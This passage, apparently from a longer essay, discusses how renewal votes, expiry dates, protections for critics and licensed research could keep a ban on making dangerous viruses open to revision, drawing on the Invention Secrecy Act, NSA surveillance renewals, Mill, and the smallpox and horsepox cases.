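Requiring renewal helps only if legislators seriously consider ending the ban. Suppose they vote every ten years and renew a mistaken ban 80 percent of the time. If nothing else can end it, the ban lasts 50 years on average. If open debate lowers the chance of renewal to 50 percent, the average falls to 20 years. But renewal votes can also end a sound ban. If each vote has a 5 percent chance of doing so, there is a 40 percent chance that the ban will lapse within ten votes. A lapse could be disastrous if a single misuse of the technology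 is enough to cause great harm, because nobody can withdraw instructions published during the gap.

American secrecy law shows how easily renewal can become routine. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but in peacetime the order normally expires after a year unless the government renews it. In recent years, more than 5,000 of these orders have been in force at a time. Some of the inventions may well still be dangerous, but outsiders can't check which ones are.

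Expiry dates have worked better when the public knew what was being renewed. In 2001, Congress set an expiry date for the law that the NSA later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and it renewed the law several times while the collection was secret. When the law came up for renewal in 2015, after Snowden had revealed the collection, Congress ended the bulk collection.

A government could reduce the danger of a lapse by setting an end date for the monitoring but not for the ban. Making one of the twelve viruses could remain a crime indefinitely, while the power to search people's messages for signs of them expired every three years unless legislators renewed it. Legislators could then drop the most intrusive power without making the viruses legal.

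### Criticism and research under the ban

A renewal vote can be well informed only if critics can speak safely. A law could forbid officials to treat opposition to the ban as grounds for suspicion, and forbid universities and funders to punish it. Mill thought newspapers should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Similarly, the law could let the biology student argue in public that the list is too long, but forbid publishing instructions for making a virus on it.

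The line is harder to draw when the evidence against a ban is itself dangerous, or when the government keeps its reasons secret. One solution is to let independent scientists see the evidence in private and publish only their conclusion. The government could also pay some of them to argue for lifting the ban. Mill would have wanted more, since he thought people should hear an opinion from those who actually believe it. If the government chose all the reviewers, it could leave out anyone who actually opposes the ban.

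Licensed research can also produce the evidence that a ban has become unnecessary. The World Health Organization lets only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep live smallpox virus, and its advisers review their research. That research helped develop tecovirimat, an antiviral drug that American regulators approved in 2018. The same year, Canadian scientists published a description of how they had made the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA. Their work suggested that guarding the remaining smallpox samples was no longer enough to prevent the disease's return, although critics thought publishing it made an attack easier.

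A licence can be too narrow to be of much use. For about fifty years, American authorities allowed only the University of Mississippi to grow cannabis for research, and scientists complained that it was unlike the cannabis people bought. Licence holders might also want to keep a permanent ban because it would protect them from competitors. The government could therefore reserve some licences for qualified scientists who expect to show that part of the ban is unnecessary, and let them work in a secure laboratory even if most reviewers think they are wrong.
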